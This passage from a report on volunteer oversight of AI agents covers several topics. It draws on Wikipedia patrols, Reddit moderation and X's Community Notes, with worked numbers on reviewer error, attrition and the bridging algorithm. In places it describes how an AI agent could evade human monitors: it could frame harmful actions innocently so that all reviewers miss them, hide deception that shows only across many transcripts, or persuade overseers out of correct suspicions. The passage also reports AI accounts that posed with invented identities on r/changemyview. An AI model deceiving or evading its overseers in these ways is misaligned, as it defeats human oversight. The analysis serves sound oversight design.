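Now suppose that each person still catches 80% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, but half of each person's errors are shared. Everyone then misses the same 10% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags the same 1% of harmless ones. The remaining errors are independent.

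| Of 1,000,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One viewer | 80 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| Two of three, independent errors | 90 | 1,184 | 7.0% |
| Two of three, half of errors shared | 87 | about 10,300 | 0.8% |
| Two of three, all errors shared | 80 | 19,998 | 0.4% |

Most of the improvement in precision disappears when half of the errors are shared. Even if only one false alarm in 20 were shared, false alerts would rise from 1,184 to about 2,070.

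Snapshot Serengeti suggests that volunteers make many of the same mistakes. If each volunteer were right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority answer would be right about 97% of the time in a group of five and more than 99% in a group of ten. Swanson and colleagues found that groups of five were right 90% of the time and groups of ten 95%. Independent errors should have made accuracy even higher than calculated, because the wrong votes would have been scattered among dozens of species.

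Someone who wants to avoid detection can also deliberately cause all the reviewers to make the same mistake. Schneier pointed out that an intruder could get past HomeGuard's spotters by holding a bush in front of him, which would fool the third spotter as easily as the first. An AI agent that explained a harmful action in innocent-sounding terms might mislead all three readers. The company would see no disagreement, so it would need experts to check a random sample of the transcripts that nobody had flagged.

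Having three people read every transcript would also take 150,000 hours a day instead of 50,000. Using the third reader only when the first two disagree would cut this to about 102,000 hours without changing the result. A quicker method, closer to HomeGuard's, is to have one person read everything and show only the flagged transcripts to two more people, passing on an alert if at least one of them agrees. If readers' errors were independent, this would take about 52,000 hours a day and produce 77 true alerts and 792 false ones, a precision of 8.8%. It would miss 23 harmful transcripts a day, compared with 10 under two-of-three voting, because nobody would recheck the transcripts that the first reader hadn't flagged.

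## Volunteer patrols on Wikipedia and Reddit

The volunteers who look after Wikipedia and Reddit usually choose their own area, such as medical articles or a forum about history, and many stay long enough to learn its rules and its regular troublemakers. They come to know one another, at least by username. Most camera viewers of the Texas border and British shops, by contrast, watched unfamiliar places alone and for a short time. The volunteers can also act on what they find, which the camera viewers could not do. A Wikipedia editor who spots a bad edit can judge it and remove it within a minute.

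Wikipedia can give strangers this much power because their mistakes are easy to fix. The site keeps earlier versions of each article, so other editors can undo a mistaken removal. A company might likewise let volunteers undo an AI agent's changes to a shared document, but a payment or an e-mail is much harder to take back.

### How Wikipedia catches a bad edit

ClueBot NG, a program that uses machine learning to recognise vandalism on Wikipedia, was reversing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month by mid-2012, half of them within five seconds, according to *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012). The paper adds that fully automatic programs catch only the most blatant cases. If somebody replaced the opening of a footballer's article with an insult, the bot would probably restore the previous version, but it might leave a false date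 of birth.

Other software scores the remaining edits and helps people find the suspicious ones. Volunteers who use Huggle see a queue of suspected vandalism with the changes highlighted, and accept or reject each edit with one click. Another tool, Twinkle, adds buttons to the ordinary website that let an editor undo all of somebody's latest changes to an article and send a ready-made warning. Patrollers who work through a queue like Huggle's see bad edits far more often than they would if they read every new edit, which should reduce the prevalence effect.

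Subtler damage may remain until somebody who knows the subject notices it. Registered Wikipedia editors have a watchlist, which shows recent changes to the articles they choose to follow. A fan who has followed a footballer's article for years might notice a false date of birth, while a patroller who knows nothing about football would probably let it through.

Administrators, experienced editors who can block accounts, deal with persistent vandals. Patrollers and bots report suspects to them on a special page. *Even Good Bots Fight*, an earlier study, had treated bots reversing one another's edits as a sign of conflict, and *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) found 54,946 such reversals on this page alone. Most of these were routine cooperation, which could easily be mistaken for conflict from the logs alone. ClueBot NG adds the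 names of serious vandals, and other bots remove the names once an administrator has decided what to do.

### When the main bot stopped working

ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for several days to several weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these outages as a natural experiment. The time Wikipedia took to reverse edits almost doubled while the bot was down. At first, a smaller share of the edits made during the outages was reversed, but people and other software eventually caught up.

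This is better evidence than a comparison of different years, because the bot's breakdown was probably unrelated to the amount of vandalism. It suggests that Wikipedia's human patrols could do the bot's work, only more slowly. But volunteers might put in extra hours for two weeks and not for a year. At the 2012 rate, if a person needed one minute to find and reverse each edit, replacing the bot would take about 670 hours a month, not counting time spent on edits that turn out to be harmless.

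The harm from a delay also depends on what happens in the meantime. If Wikipedia volunteers take longer to remove an insult, a few more people read it, but an AI agent that is deleting files could finish the job before a slower reviewer opened its transcript.

### Newcomers who meant well

The number of people making at least five edits a month on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. Halfaker and colleagues suspected that the patrols contributed to the decline by rejecting newcomers who were trying to help.

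They tested this by taking a random sample of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. They and some Wikipedia volunteers judged each person's first editing session without knowing when it had taken place, separating vandals and people who did damage for fun from people who were at least trying to contribute. The share of newcomers with good intentions fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006 and then stayed fairly steady, but the way these newcomers were treated changed much more.

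| Newcomers with good intentions | First half of 2006 | About a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reversed in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Were still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

Each percentage comes from only about 80 people, so the exact size of the change is uncertain, but the share who stayed did not recover in later years.

First-session reversals cannot explain most of the fall in the share of newcomers who stayed. Even if every newcomer who had an edit reversed had left for good, and everyone else had been as likely to stay as before, the increase in reversals would have reduced that share from 25.6% to about 22.3%, less than a quarter of the actual drop. Some of the rest may have come from deleted articles, later rejections and increasingly complicated rules. Using a statistical model, Halfaker and colleagues also found a decline over time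 that rejection did not account for, and they claim only that the community's reactions caused the decline "at least in part".

Rejection still seems to have affected whether newcomers stayed. In the same model, good-faith newcomers who had an edit reversed had about 40% lower odds of staying. The odds were lower still if the edit was reversed with a tool such as Huggle, but this estimate is so imprecise that the additional effect could be anything from almost none to almost total. Among 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, including vandals, the odds of staying were half as high when an edit was reversed with a tool as when it was reversed without one.

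The tools may have done harm by removing conversation. By custom, Wikipedia editors whose edits are reversed can raise the matter on the article's discussion page. When newcomers did this, editors who had reversed them by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Twinkle users replied 53% of the time on average, and Huggle users only 7%. Another 918 newcomers tried to start discussions with bots, which could not reply. Halfaker and colleagues also suggest that giving patrollers a choice between accepting and rejecting an edit discourages them from repairing one that is clumsy but useful.

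Patrollers had good reasons to be strict. Wikipedia had suffered embarrassing cases of libel, and many of the rejected edits probably did break its rules. False alarms therefore don't account for all the newcomers who left, since a correct rejection can also drive away someone who would have learned the rules. The number of vandals stopped doesn't measure this loss. To measure it, an operator has to track what happens to the people whose work the patrols reject.

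### The hours that Reddit's moderators give

Reddit consists of many communities called subreddits. Volunteer moderators write most of each community's rules, remove posts and ban users, while Reddit enforces some rules across the whole site. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) estimates from private logs of moderators' actions that Reddit's moderators together worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. At $20 an hour, the median American rate for similar freelance work, their work was worth $3.4 million a year. That was 2.8% of Reddit's 2019 revenue, according to the University of Minnesota's *Unpaid social media moderators perform labor worth at least $3.4 million*.

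The real total is probably much higher than 466 hours a day. Northwestern University's *Unpaid social media moderators* (2022) puts the number of moderators on a given day at about 21,500, which would mean an average of 78 seconds each. Many moderators may do very little on a typical day. But logs may also miss some work, such as reading a long argument and deciding to leave it alone, and Li and colleagues call their figure a minimum for reasons like this.

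Even several times that many hours would be far fewer than the 50,000 a day needed to read every transcript in the earlier AI example. Reddit's moderators do not try to read everything. Simple filters pick out some posts by keyword and users report others, so moderators depend on what users notice and choose to report.

The dollar figure also only estimates the cost of hiring freelancers for the same hours, and freelancers would not know a community's history or have its members' trust. A company cannot assume that volunteers will always be willing to work unpaid. *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators* reports that the internet company America Online paid $15 million to settle a claim for wages by volunteers who had helped run its communities.

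The number of hours worked is a poor measure of how tiring the work is. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, describes the newer task of keeping out AI-generated text as "grueling". Gilbert studies online communities and moderates AskHistorians, a subreddit where experts answer questions about history. This account is well informed, but AskHistorians has unusually demanding standards, so we can't tell from it how common burnout is among moderators in general.

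### The protest of 2023

In 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge outside developers for access to its data. The developers of several popular apps for reading Reddit could not afford the new prices, and many moderators relied on such apps or other outside tools. On 12 June, moderators of thousands of subreddits made them private, which shut out most users. Many planned to reopen them after two days, but some subreddits stayed closed longer. Reddit kept the charges and warned moderators that it could replace those who refused to reopen. Most of the subreddits reopened over the following weeks.

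The protest did not stop the charges, but it showed how suddenly an unpaid workforce can withdraw. Casual volunteers tend to leave one at a time, as do contributors to X's Community Notes, and an operator can try to replace them gradually. Reddit's moderators knew one another and controlled access to their communities, which made them effective overseers. This also let them all strike on the same day when they had the same grievance.

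An AI company could avoid part of this problem by not letting volunteers shut anything down. But if half of the 50,000 volunteers in the earlier example stopped work together, half a million transcripts a day would still go unread. The company would need to decide in advance how to cover the gap. The 2011 ClueBot NG outages offer limited reassurance, because people filled in for the software then, whereas in a strike software would have to do the volunteers' work, including the difficult cases it had been passing to them.

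Recruiting replacements for the strikers would take less time than rebuilding the lost experience. Volunteers who can quit publicly also have some independence from the company they oversee, which may lead outsiders to trust their judgement more. A company would have less reason to listen to critical overseers if it could dismiss them without consequences.

### AI-written comments on r/changemyview

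On the subreddit r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI models to take part. They published a summary of the results as *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

For each post, the models drafted 16 replies, and another model chose the best. A semi-automatic account then published it, usually after about 15 minutes. For some replies, the models also received guesses about the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model inferred from the person's earlier posts. The accounts also invented personal histories. Examples in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* include accounts posing as a rape victim, a worker at a domestic violence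 shelter and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

Counts of the comments differ. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users* gives 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in the archive that moderators later released. Some comments may have disappeared before anyone saved them. Either figure is roughly 10 to 15 comments a day, in a community of almost 4 million members.

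The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025, after it had ended, and they told users on 26 April. Reddit also said it had not known what was happening, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It had still removed 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’*. The other 13 were active when the moderators made their announcement. Reddit's chief legal officer credited the company's detection of fake accounts for the removals, but its systems may have reacted to how the accounts behaved without anyone recognising that AI had written the comments.

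Some users may have suspected that AI wrote the comments, although the researchers' summary says that users "never raised concerns" about this. The subreddit's rules seem to have discouraged people from voicing such suspicions in public. In the announcement to users, CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the moderators had to explain that Rule 3 would not prevent anyone from discussing the fake accounts under that post. Users who had suspected an account earlier may have kept quiet or reported it privately, though the announcement does not mention any such reports.

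A single comment was hard to judge because the models had written it to sound like a sincere member of the community. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 657 of the archived comments claimed some personal identity or experience, an average of about 20 per account. A suspicious reader who compared an account's comments might have found contradictions. People checking AI agents could face the same problem if each saw only one transcript, because a pattern of deception may be visible only across many.

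The AI comments were also persuasive. Between 9% and 18% of them earned a delta, depending on the method, against about 3% of human comments. This comparison probably overstates the models' advantage, because the human figure includes hasty replies, while each AI comment was the best of 16. The researchers also left out posts that had since been deleted, which were more than half. Still, the results give some reason to worry that an AI system could talk its overseers out of a correct suspicion.

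In effect, the researchers had run an unannounced seeded test on people who had never agreed to one. They apologised for breaking the community's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators filed a complaint, and the university formally warned the lead researcher and said the results would not be published. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Gilbert asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots. An AI oversight scheme could avoid most of this damage by telling volunteers when they join that some items will be tests.

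### Keeping out AI text in 2026

In March 2026 English Wikipedia banned editors from using text generated by language models to write or edit articles. Editors may still use AI to polish their own writing, if it adds no new passages, and to help with translation, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). InternetUA also reports that Wikipedia blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without permission. Kitson's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says* (2026) reports that Jimmy Wales, the site's co-founder, does not trust AI to edit articles directly. But Wales thinks that agents could usefully tell editors about obscure news they would otherwise miss, with people still judging what the agents find.

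The ban is hard to enforce because patrollers used to treat a newcomer's clumsy or boastful prose as a warning sign, and AI can now produce a neutral, encyclopaedic tone in seconds. Sage Ross, a longtime editor, made this point at a panel summarised in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). Ross also said that AI still often fails to match a claim to a source that supports it. Ellia Lebleu, a volunteer, also discusses unreliable citations in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026). Checking a citation means finding and reading the source, which takes far longer than recognising an insult.

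Software can narrow the search for AI-written text. Wiki Education, which helps university classes write for Wikipedia, tested a detector from the company Pangram on several years of student work. The detector flagged nothing written before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. That suggests a low false alarm rate for student writing but does not show how much AI text the detector misses. Teachers on the panel treated a flag as a reason to look at the work and talk to the student.

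Reddit has no single rule on AI content. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) found that some subreddits ban it, others allow it under conditions such as one post a week, and some do not mention it. One AI art community forbids members to question whether an image came from AI, and another accepts only AI-generated images. On r/RealOrAI, members judge together whether pictures, videos and recordings are genuine, and anyone who says an item is AI-generated must explain why. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) collected 7,945 of its posts and 288,277 comments, about 36 per post. The explanations let members correct one another, but people who read earlier answers before giving their own are not judging independently.

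Gilbert cites estimates that AI generates about 5% of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia, compared with as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and gives volunteers part of the credit. The sites differ in many other ways, and the Wikipedia estimate dates from 2024, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the volunteers do. Undetected AI text could also make the figures too low.

Reddit moderators now have their own AI tool, Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rules (Horne, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, 2026). Moderators choose whether it removes suspect posts or only flags them for review. Reddit tested the optional tool in more than 700 communities and planned to offer it more widely later in 2026. It should save moderators time, but automatic removal could repeat Wikipedia's mistake if newcomers have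 nobody to ask about a rejected post. Reddit still asks users to prove they are human only when it suspects a bot (Novaknown, *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the number of volunteers is now rising or falling. The figures for Wikipedia's decline after 2007 and Reddit's 21,500 moderators in 2022 are too old to show the current trend. InternetUA reports an 8% fall in Wikipedia's human traffic, which Wales called significant but not catastrophic. People usually read Wikipedia before they start editing it, so a lasting fall could leave it with fewer recruits just as suspicious edits are taking longer to check.

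## Community Notes: how ratings become decisions and why contributors leave

On the social network X, a contributor to Community Notes can publish a correction only if other contributors agree, including some who usually disagree with one another. Wikipedia patrollers can undo edits without such agreement, as Reddit moderators can when deleting posts. The scheme began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, an American pilot on what was then Twitter, and now accepts contributors worldwide. X releases the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outsiders can check the scheme's results much more closely than those of the camera schemes.

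### From a proposed note to a published one

Suppose somebody posts an old photograph of a flood on X and claims it shows this morning's storm. A contributor can write a note saying where the picture came from, usually with a link to a source. At first only other contributors can see the note, and they rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Software recalculates the note's score about once an hour. If the note reaches "helpful" status, everyone on X sees it below the post. Otherwise it stays hidden from other users, either as "not helpful" or, far more often, as "needs more ratings". The status can change for two weeks and then locks.

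New contributors can only rate notes at first. To earn the right to write them, they must rate at least five notes in line with the status those notes eventually receive (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*). This requirement gives X some evidence of a person's judgement, which the Texas cameras' operator never had. But it also rewards people for predicting the consensus, which may be wrong. By March 2025, 36% of the people enrolled had earned the right to write notes. Writers can lose this right if their notes repeatedly receive the status "not helpful".

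Since June 2024, any user with a verified phone number has been able to request a note. In the Bouchaud and Ramaciotti data, 17% of posts with at least five requests eventually received a published note.

### How the score discounts one-sided support

If X simply counted votes, the larger or more active political side could publish whatever it liked. Community Notes instead uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. The software turns each rating into a number (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful, 0 for not helpful) and tries to predict it:

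predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Leniency is how generously a rater tends to rate. The rater and the note each have a viewpoint, which is a position on a scale with zero in the middle. If both are on the same side of zero, the product of their viewpoints is positive and raises the predicted rating. If they are on opposite sides, the product is negative and lowers it. The note's helpfulness is the support that the other terms don't explain.

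The software estimates every value from the ratings alone, with no data on who is on the left or the right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the resulting scale matched the main political divide in all 13 countries they studied. About 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of the scale, and about 95% of notes on Democrats' posts fell on the other.

According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note under X's core model needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and must meet some other conditions. X also runs several variants of this model.

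Suppose two notes each have ten raters, who all choose "helpful". Note A's raters all have a viewpoint of +1, while five of Note B's are at +1 and five are at −1. For every rater, the overall average and leniency add up to 0.20.

| | Note A: support from one side | Note B: support from both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Average + leniency | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint | 0.58 | 0 |
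| Predicted rating | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Published? | No | Yes |

The software penalises large values when it fits the model, and penalises helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint. It can fit Note A's ratings with the smallest penalty by giving the note a strong viewpoint. This doesn't work for Note B, because a viewpoint that raised the predicted ratings for five raters would lower them for the other five, so the software has to attribute the support to helpfulness. The example uses the penalties that Laprevotte reports but holds the raters' values fixed, whereas the real software estimates all the values together.

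Note A may be accurate. Ten more "helpful" ratings from the other side would raise its helpfulness to 0.55, and X could publish it, while ten "not helpful" ratings from that side would leave it at 0.21.

The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings, as if every note began with about nine ratings that gave it no support. If raters score a note 0.8 higher than the rest of the model predicts, the note needs nine ratings to reach 0.40. It needs 18 if the difference is 0.6, and 36 if it is 0.5. This stops a few friends from quickly voting a note into publication, but it also delays good notes that few people have seen.

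X's team says a note needs, in practice, at least about ten ratings to get a verdict. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than that (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). The other 46% had enough ratings but no verdict, presumably because their raters disagreed, were lukewarm or came mostly from one side.

### Who writes notes and how long they stay

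The 2026 version of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that 1,408,000 people had written or rated at least one note by June 2026. About 605,000 are active in a given month, but only about 40,000 of them write a note. By comparison, Wikipedia has more than 250,000 monthly editors. Since 2024, the top 1% of Community Notes authors have written 36% of all helpful notes, and the top 7.5% have written half.

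Each new group of authors has been less likely to stay than the one before.

| First note written in | Still writing a year later |
|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 46% |
| Second half of 2023 | 40% |
| First half of 2024 | 34% |
| Second half of 2024 | 31% |

Of the Community Notes authors who started in the first half of 2023, 29% were still writing two years later. On Wikipedia in 2007, about 12% of well-meaning newcomers were still editing after two months. Community Notes' rate is higher partly because its authors must first rate enough notes to earn the right to write, which removes many people who would have left quickly.

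The operator in the earlier example had 50,000 volunteers and lost half of them every month. If 31% stayed for a year, as with Community Notes, about 34,500 would leave over that year, an average of roughly 2,900 a month. An AI company may not retain volunteers this well, because occasionally writing a note is a much smaller commitment than reading transcripts for an hour a day.

The number of authors stopped growing in 2024, once people in every country could join. Indicator (2025) reported that monthly authors fell by 8.4% in the first ten months of 2025 compared with a year earlier, and notes by 26%, but the average number of people writing in Japanese rose by 8%. Mantzarlis, who co-founded Indicator, was also the founding director of a network of professional fact-checkers, whose members compete with crowdsourced checking, though the underlying data are public.

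Most authors rarely see their notes published. Since 2024, 9.4% of notes have ended up as "helpful", 87.1% as "needs more ratings" and the rest as "not helpful". Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put the "helpful" share at 12%, but they count only notes that called a post misleading, and appear to leave out those with fewer than five ratings. According to Fortune (2025), the research group DDIA found that the rate for English notes fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the rate for Spanish notes rose from 3.6% to 7.1%.

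### Whether publication keeps people writing

Contributors might leave because nobody sees their notes. To test this, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing people whose first note scored just above 0.40, the threshold for publication, with people whose first note scored just below it. A note at 0.42 is probably no better than one at 0.38, so a clear difference in what the two groups did next would probably be due to publication. Comparing all published contributors with everyone else would not show this, since published contributors may be keener or more skilled to begin with.

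A note's score changes as ratings arrive, so some notes that ended below 0.40 had been public for a while. X also lets a published note's score fall to 0.39 before hiding it. The researchers therefore excluded notes within 0.01 of the 0.40 threshold and adjusted for whether each remaining note had ever been public.

About 69% of authors just below the threshold wrote a second note. Publication raised this chance by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the true effect could be large, zero or slightly negative. A simpler version of the analysis gave 3.3 points, and its interval also includes zero. In 2025 Indicator reported an effect of 5% from an earlier version of the study and said it appeared to confirm that publication motivates people. The newer estimate is larger but is weaker evidence for that conclusion.

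Even if publication of a first note raises retention by 9.6 percentage points, the falling publication rate would explain little of the fall in retention. Between January 2024 and February 2025, the share of new authors who wrote again within four months fell from 67% to 54%. X published 13.1% of notes in March 2024, when the share was at its highest, but only 8.2% by May 2025. If first notes fared like notes in general, the share of new authors whose first note was published would have fallen by 4.9 points, lowering retention by about half a point. With an effect of 23.5 points, the top of the interval, retention would have fallen by just over one point. Repeated failure to get published may discourage people more than a single failure, but this comparison covers only first notes.

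In May 2025, X had an outage, and for several days its users could not see any notes. The number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. Indicator reported at the time that people still wrote about 1,200 notes on the worst day, compared with about 1,750 a day before the outage, but the number reaching "helpful" status fell from about 130 a day to 19.

Many people evidently kept writing when nobody could see the result, but they may not have noticed the problem. The fall in activity is also hard to interpret, because some people who wanted to rate notes probably couldn't find them. Lead Stories' *Community Notes On X Appear To Be Down* (2025) reports that proposed notes had disappeared from posts for contributors too. The day with only 19 helpful notes, 26 May, was a public holiday in the United States.

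### Correcting opponents and helping strangers

Political rivalry motivates many contributors. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) summarises research finding that they disproportionately flag posts by the other side as misleading and rate notes from their own side as more helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) also describes partisanship as central to what contributors choose to check and how they rate it.

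Partisan motives are less harmful here than they sound. Somebody who dislikes a politician has a good reason to keep looking for that politician's errors, and the bridging algorithm publishes their notes only if people on the other side also find them helpful. But the scheme needs enough partisans on each side. Volunteers checking AI agents would have no obvious opponents, although some might join because they distrust the company that made the agent.

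Others describe a civic purpose. Mantzarlis spoke to a few of the most active contributors, and most wanted to make the internet slightly better. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports that Zach Lewis, a 21-year-old software engineer in California, joined because friends had taken hydroxychloroquine after believing false claims about COVID-19. A Norwegian contributor liked the idea of Community Notes but left X because he disapproved of how the site had changed, which shows that an operator can lose volunteers for reasons unrelated to the task.

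Some contributors mainly want to influence other contributors. By March 2025, 27% of notes argued that a post did not need a correction. X never publishes these notes, so their writers cannot have been hoping for a public audience. Companies also contribute, and the most prolific contributor in 2025 was a startup called Web3 Antivirus. Indicator treated its output as a sign of how badly X was failing to control cryptocurrency scams.

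### Difficult claims attract fewer ratings

Contributors choose which notes to rate and seem to avoid difficult ones. For *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) collected 2,250 posts about vaccines for which somebody had proposed a note between January 2024 and June 2025. They asked 382 Americans to judge how believable the claims were and how hard they would be to check, with two people assigned to each post.

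Difficult claims attracted as many proposed notes as easy ones, but fewer people rated those notes. The best note on the hardest claims received about 25 fewer ratings than the best note on the easiest. The number of "not helpful" ratings did not change significantly, so the main problem was low participation rather than objections. About one in nine easy-to-check posts received a published note, compared with one in 22 posts that were both believable and hard to check.

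Wack and colleagues also had an AI model check the claims, and it did not judge the difficult ones more likely to be true. But notes on difficult claims had slightly fewer sources, and raters more often said these notes missed key points, so some of them may have deserved less support. Only 155 of the posts received a published note, and the two people who judged each post's difficulty often disagreed.

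"Laziness" may also be an unfair description. Someone who doesn't understand a claim about vaccine trials is right not to rate a note about it, and it's impossible to tell from the data whether contributors skipped notes for this reason or to avoid effort. Either way, a company that let volunteers choose which AI transcripts to read would probably get many reviews of the simple ones and few of the harder ones. US HomeGuard was designed to avoid this problem by assigning photos to its spotters.

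### Accuracy, delay and spread

Published notes seem to be reliable. In a study that Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite, medical professionals checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found 97% of them accurate. Other researchers have found that published notes largely agree with professional fact-checkers, although the notes sometimes rely on those fact-checkers' work. In the terms used for the camera schemes, Community Notes has high precision, partly because it leaves most notes unpublished, but this lowers its hit rate.

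Notes also slow the spread of the posts they correct. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) compared each post that received a note with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other posts that had spread similarly before the note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, posts with notes received 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes than their controls. Another study, which Miller and colleagues cite, found a 62% reduction in spread and roughly double the odds that the author would delete the post.

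Notes that appeared within 12 hours of the post cut reposts by about half, while those that appeared after 47 hours had very little effect. In early 2025, half of the notes that became public did so within 4 hours 47 minutes of being written, but the median delay between the original post and the note becoming public was 15 hours 17 minutes. So much of the delay seems to come before anyone writes the note. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) also found a median delay of more than 15 hours, and points out that posts get most of their views in the first few hours.

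Laprevotte cites research finding that notes typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If a note then prevents 46% of the remaining 20%, it reduces total engagement by only about 9%. This is a rough estimate because it combines figures from different studies and ignores posts that authors delete.

### Posts that divide people

Requiring agreement across the divide also makes it hard to correct posts about the most divisive subjects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined notes written between a month before and a week after each of four elections.

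| Election | Election notes published | All notes published in the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, 39% of notes about scams, fraud and impersonation, which few people on either side want to defend, became public. Published notes appeared on about 3% of Elon Musk's posts that had proposed notes, and on fewer than 0.1% of such posts from Kamala Harris's campaign. These shares may be too low because the researchers could not retrieve deleted posts, and users more often delete posts that carry a published note.

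A low publication rate does not prove that X withheld accurate notes, because people may write more bad ones during an election. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk has sued, examined notes it considered accurate about the 2024 American election and found that X never displayed 74% of them. NewsGuard found no published note for 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the November 2026 midterms, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Both groups chose which claims or notes to count, but their findings are consistent with those of the larger study.

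X could lower the threshold and publish more notes on divisive subjects. ISD warns that the scheme might then lose some of the trust it has earned by publishing only notes that both sides accept. Coordinated groups can also exploit the need for agreement by voting against notes they dislike.

Most AI transcripts would not split volunteers along party lines, because questions such as whether an agent leaked a customer list have little to do with politics. Some questions are clearly political, such as whether a chatbot's answer about abortion is biased. A bridging algorithm would leave many of these undecided, and the company would need another way to settle them.

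### Publishing notes by precedent

Laprevotte's November 2026 proposal is meant to rescue notes that have good ratings but too few of them. Laprevotte found 529,847 undecided notes that met all of the core model's conditions except the 0.40 threshold. About a third would reach it if they kept receiving ratings as good as the ones they had. But many would never reach it because people had stopped rating them. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no more ratings from established contributors after the first day.

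The proposed rule compares a note's ratings with those of notes that X has already decided. It describes each note by eight numbers, four for each side of the viewpoint scale: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters far from the centre. X would publish a note if:

- its ratings were at least as strong on all eight numbers as those of five notes already published;
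- no note already rejected had ratings at least as strong as its own on all eight;
- its total support was worth about eight typical ratings or more;
- it would still qualify after one more strongly negative rating.

The subject of the earlier notes doesn't matter, so a note about a flood could qualify because X had published five notes about football that had weaker support.

Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. X published 91,670 of them. The rule would have published 75% of those, plus 35,945 that X did not. Publishing every note that either system chose would have raised the share published from 10.7% to 14.9%. For notes that both chose, the rule would have published a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did.

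Laprevotte judged the notes' quality using ratings from contributors who had been shown notes at random by X. They found the additional notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the notes that only X published and 90.8% for X's published notes overall. The additional notes were a little worse than X's average published note but about as good as its more marginal choices. About a third of the additional notes that the rule published before their status locked no longer qualified once later ratings arrived. The rule would make it harder for small groups to suppress notes but easier for them to promote their own.

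Saving an hour would help only a little, because the median delay is about 15 hours. The rule probably wouldn't help much with election notes either, because it still requires support from both sides. An AI company might use the rule to decide cases with fewer ratings, but it would first need a record of sound decisions for new cases to match.

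## Biased and bad-faith ratings in Community Notes

A contributor might vote "not helpful" on an accurate note about a politician they support because they sincerely think it is unfair, because they want to hide it even though they know it is accurate, or because they belong to a group that has agreed to vote it down. X receives the same rating in each case but needs a different defence against each. The bridging algorithm deals with sincere partisans by requiring support from both sides. X also has a filter that removes unreliable raters, and software that looks for suspiciously similar voting by groups.

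### Why published notes disappear

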